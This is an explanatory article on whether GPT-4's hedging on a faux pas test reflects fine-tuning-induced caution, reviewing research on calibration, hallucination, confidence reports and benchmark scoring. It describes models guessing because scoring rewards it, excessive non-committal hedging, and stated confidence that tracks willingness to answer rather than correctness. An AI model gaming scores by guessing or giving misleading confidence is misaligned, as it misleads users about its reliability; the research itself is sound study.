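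The paper's claim about competence is limited because the team inferred what GPT-4 could do from its performance on a reworded question and had no separate measure of competence. Strachan added that there was no evidence yet that models could use inferences about mental states to guide their interactions with people, as the paper says people do. The team hoped to study this next. They thought a model's failure to commit might irritate the person talking to it, but might also make that person curious.

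### Does fine-tuning make models cautious?

LLaMA 2 is also a fine-tuned chat model, so fine-tuning does not always produce non-committal answers. GPT-3.5 further complicates the link between fine-tuning and caution, because it was even less willing than GPT-4 to answer the original belief question but always chose a side in the belief likelihood test. If its training made it cautious, that caution depended heavily on how the question was worded.

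These results show that "fine-tuning" is too broad a name for the cause, but they do not refute the published explanation, which is about OpenAI's particular measures. A proper test would ask the same model the same question before and after the relevant training.

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind for GPT-4, though on a different task. It measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% probability to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Calibration was good before reinforcement learning, a stage of fine-tuning that rewards some answers over others, and substantially worse afterwards.

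Fine-tuning changed how GPT-4 handled uncertainty, but the charts can't show whether the model became more reluctant to answer, because the only options were A, B, C and D, with no "it is unclear". A model could also be overconfident when it picks a letter and still write very cautious sentences.

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have not had this further training, with fine-tuned versions. They gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of several Qwen and Llama models, all newer than LLaMA 2, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they added up the probabilities of every word or fragment that could begin the right answer, such as "Saint" and "St" for Saint Basil's Cathedral.

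They counted a wrong answer as a commitment failure if the model had given these openings a total probability of at least 20%. Such failures made up 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest fine-tuned models and 47% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Despite its name, this failure is closer to the opposite of GPT-4's problem with faux pas. GPT-4 could identify the likely answer but wouldn't assert it, whereas these models asserted a wrong answer even though they had assigned the right one a fair probability. The percentages may also exaggerate how often the models were close to answering correctly. In about 80% of the failures, the answer began correctly and then went wrong, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model was about to name the economist.

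The comparison with base models is more informative. Yeom and colleagues looked at the failures in which even the first word was wrong and measured how much probability the model had given that word:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Base models of both families | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |

Fine-tuning made the larger models more decisive, even when they were wrong. This is good evidence against a general rule that fine-tuning makes models hold back, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4 and Lisa, because the questions asked for a name or another short fact. The marking also counted any answer without the right name as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would have counted as one.

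The missing experiment would compare the probabilities that a base model and its chat version assign to "no" and "it is unclear" after the curtains story. Meta released both versions of LLaMA 2, but the chat version didn't hedge on this test, so LLaMA 2 is the wrong model for tracing the caution. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's parameters.

### A request for the most likely answer

The study of ChatGPT in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* provides slightly later evidence from the faux pas test itself. The researchers collected their data from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2023. They used OpenAI's programming interface instead of the ChatGPT website and ran each test ten times per model and language.

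Because the models often gave several possible answers in pilot tests, the researchers told them to give only the most likely one, to be brief and to imagine themselves in the characters' place. The team used the adult version of the test, which has six scored questions per story, and dropped one of the ten faux pas stories because answers were missing. This left a maximum of 54 points per run.

They also counted answers that contained an uncertainty marker, such as "maybe" or "probably". They scored this separately, so "she probably forgot" could earn the point and still count as hedged.

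| | Average score out of 54 | Answers with a marker, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 49.6 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4, German | 49.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | 45.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, German | 43.3 | 18.7 |

GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo and also hedged more. Hedging clearly didn't prevent a good score under these rules.

The high scores agree with the result of the faux pas likelihood test. A separate team used another version of the test in two languages and found that GPT-4 did nearly as well as people when asked for the most likely answer. But the team had no comparison group without that instruction, so it can't separate the instruction's effect from that of the scoring or the model version. The team reports scores only for the faux pas stories, so a bias towards finding a faux pas could also have raised them.

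The uncertainty markers are harder to interpret because the researchers reported them by story, not by question. In seven of the nine stories, GPT-4's English answers contained 19 to 21 markers over ten runs, or about two per story in each run. Two of the six questions practically invite a guess, because they ask why the respondent thinks the speaker made the remark and how the other character felt. If most of the markers were in the answers to those two questions, GPT-4 may have answered the belief question quite plainly. The request for the "most likely" answer could also have prompted some of the markers.

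A count of markers in people's answers exists for the Story Comprehension Test, in which respondents explain why a character said or did something, but not for the faux pas test. About 6% of people's answers contained a marker, compared with 27–30% of GPT-4's. This is better evidence that GPT-4 was unusually cautious about social questions, although the researchers note that it could have picked up hedging as a style in training. A hedged answer such as "perhaps she forgot" still offers an explanation, unlike "the story doesn't say".

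GPT-5 was available by the time the researchers wrote up their results, and they noted that its theory of mind still needed systematic evaluation. Their faux pas scores, like those of Becchio's team, are for models from 2023.

### Confidence and willingness to answer

The faux pas likelihood test did not show how sure GPT-4 was that Lisa did not know. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the percentage GPT-4 would give if asked.

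Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model was given its answer again and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The models were not told about this choice until after they had rated their confidence.

If a model's stated confidence reflects its chance of being right, it should predict whether an answer is right about as well as it predicts whether the model will later stand by that answer. Kumaran compared the two on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings in words scored only 0.53–0.65 for predicting whether an answer was right, and 0.05 to 0.26 higher for predicting whether the model would stand by it. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options mostly showed no such gap. A percentage from GPT-4 might therefore have been another measure of its willingness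 to answer.

The models also differed greatly in how often they withheld answers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, four models were right between 54% and 65% of the time but withheld between 9% and 72% of their answers. This is a much clearer separation between ability and tendency to answer than Becchio's team could show. The two aren't completely independent, because every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

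Kumaran also examined the internal activity of two open-weight models from Google. Activity just after an answer predicted whether the model would later stand by it. In one of them, Gemma 4, artificially changing activity associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld answers. So a model can have something like the disposition that hyperconservatism assumes. But all these models were fine-tuned and the questions had nothing to do with faux pas, so the experiment does not show where GPT-4's caution came from.

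### Marks for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, think the usual way of marking tests pushes models away from caution and towards guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing is always a better strategy than answering "I don't know", which can't earn a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

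Becchio's team marked the belief question in the same way, so "it is unclear" scored no better than a confident "yes, she knew".

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before answering. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

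Suppose a model is 80% sure that Lisa did not know about the curtains:

| Required confidence | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for "no" | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original marking) | 0 | 0.80 | "No" |
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 | "No" |
| 75% | 3 | 0.20 | "No" |
| 90% | 9 | −1.00 | "It is unclear" |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

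People seem to have assumed that the belief question required only moderate confidence, while GPT-4 answered as if it required near certainty. The question did not specify a threshold. The faux pas likelihood test in effect set the threshold at 50%, and GPT-4 then answered every time. Repeating the original question with several stated thresholds would show how sure GPT-4 was and whether its caution was excessive.

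A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows how much the marking can hide. It compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answered slightly more of the questions correctly, but when gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Models from one developer can therefore differ greatly in caution while getting nearly the same number of questions right. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since the two models differ in other ways. OpenAI says that, under its guidelines for model behaviour, admitting uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. By that standard, "it is unclear" would be a respectable answer about Lisa.

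Penalizing wrong answers would have made GPT-4's faux pas result easier to interpret, but it would not have exposed a bias in LLaMA 2, because every story had the same right answer.
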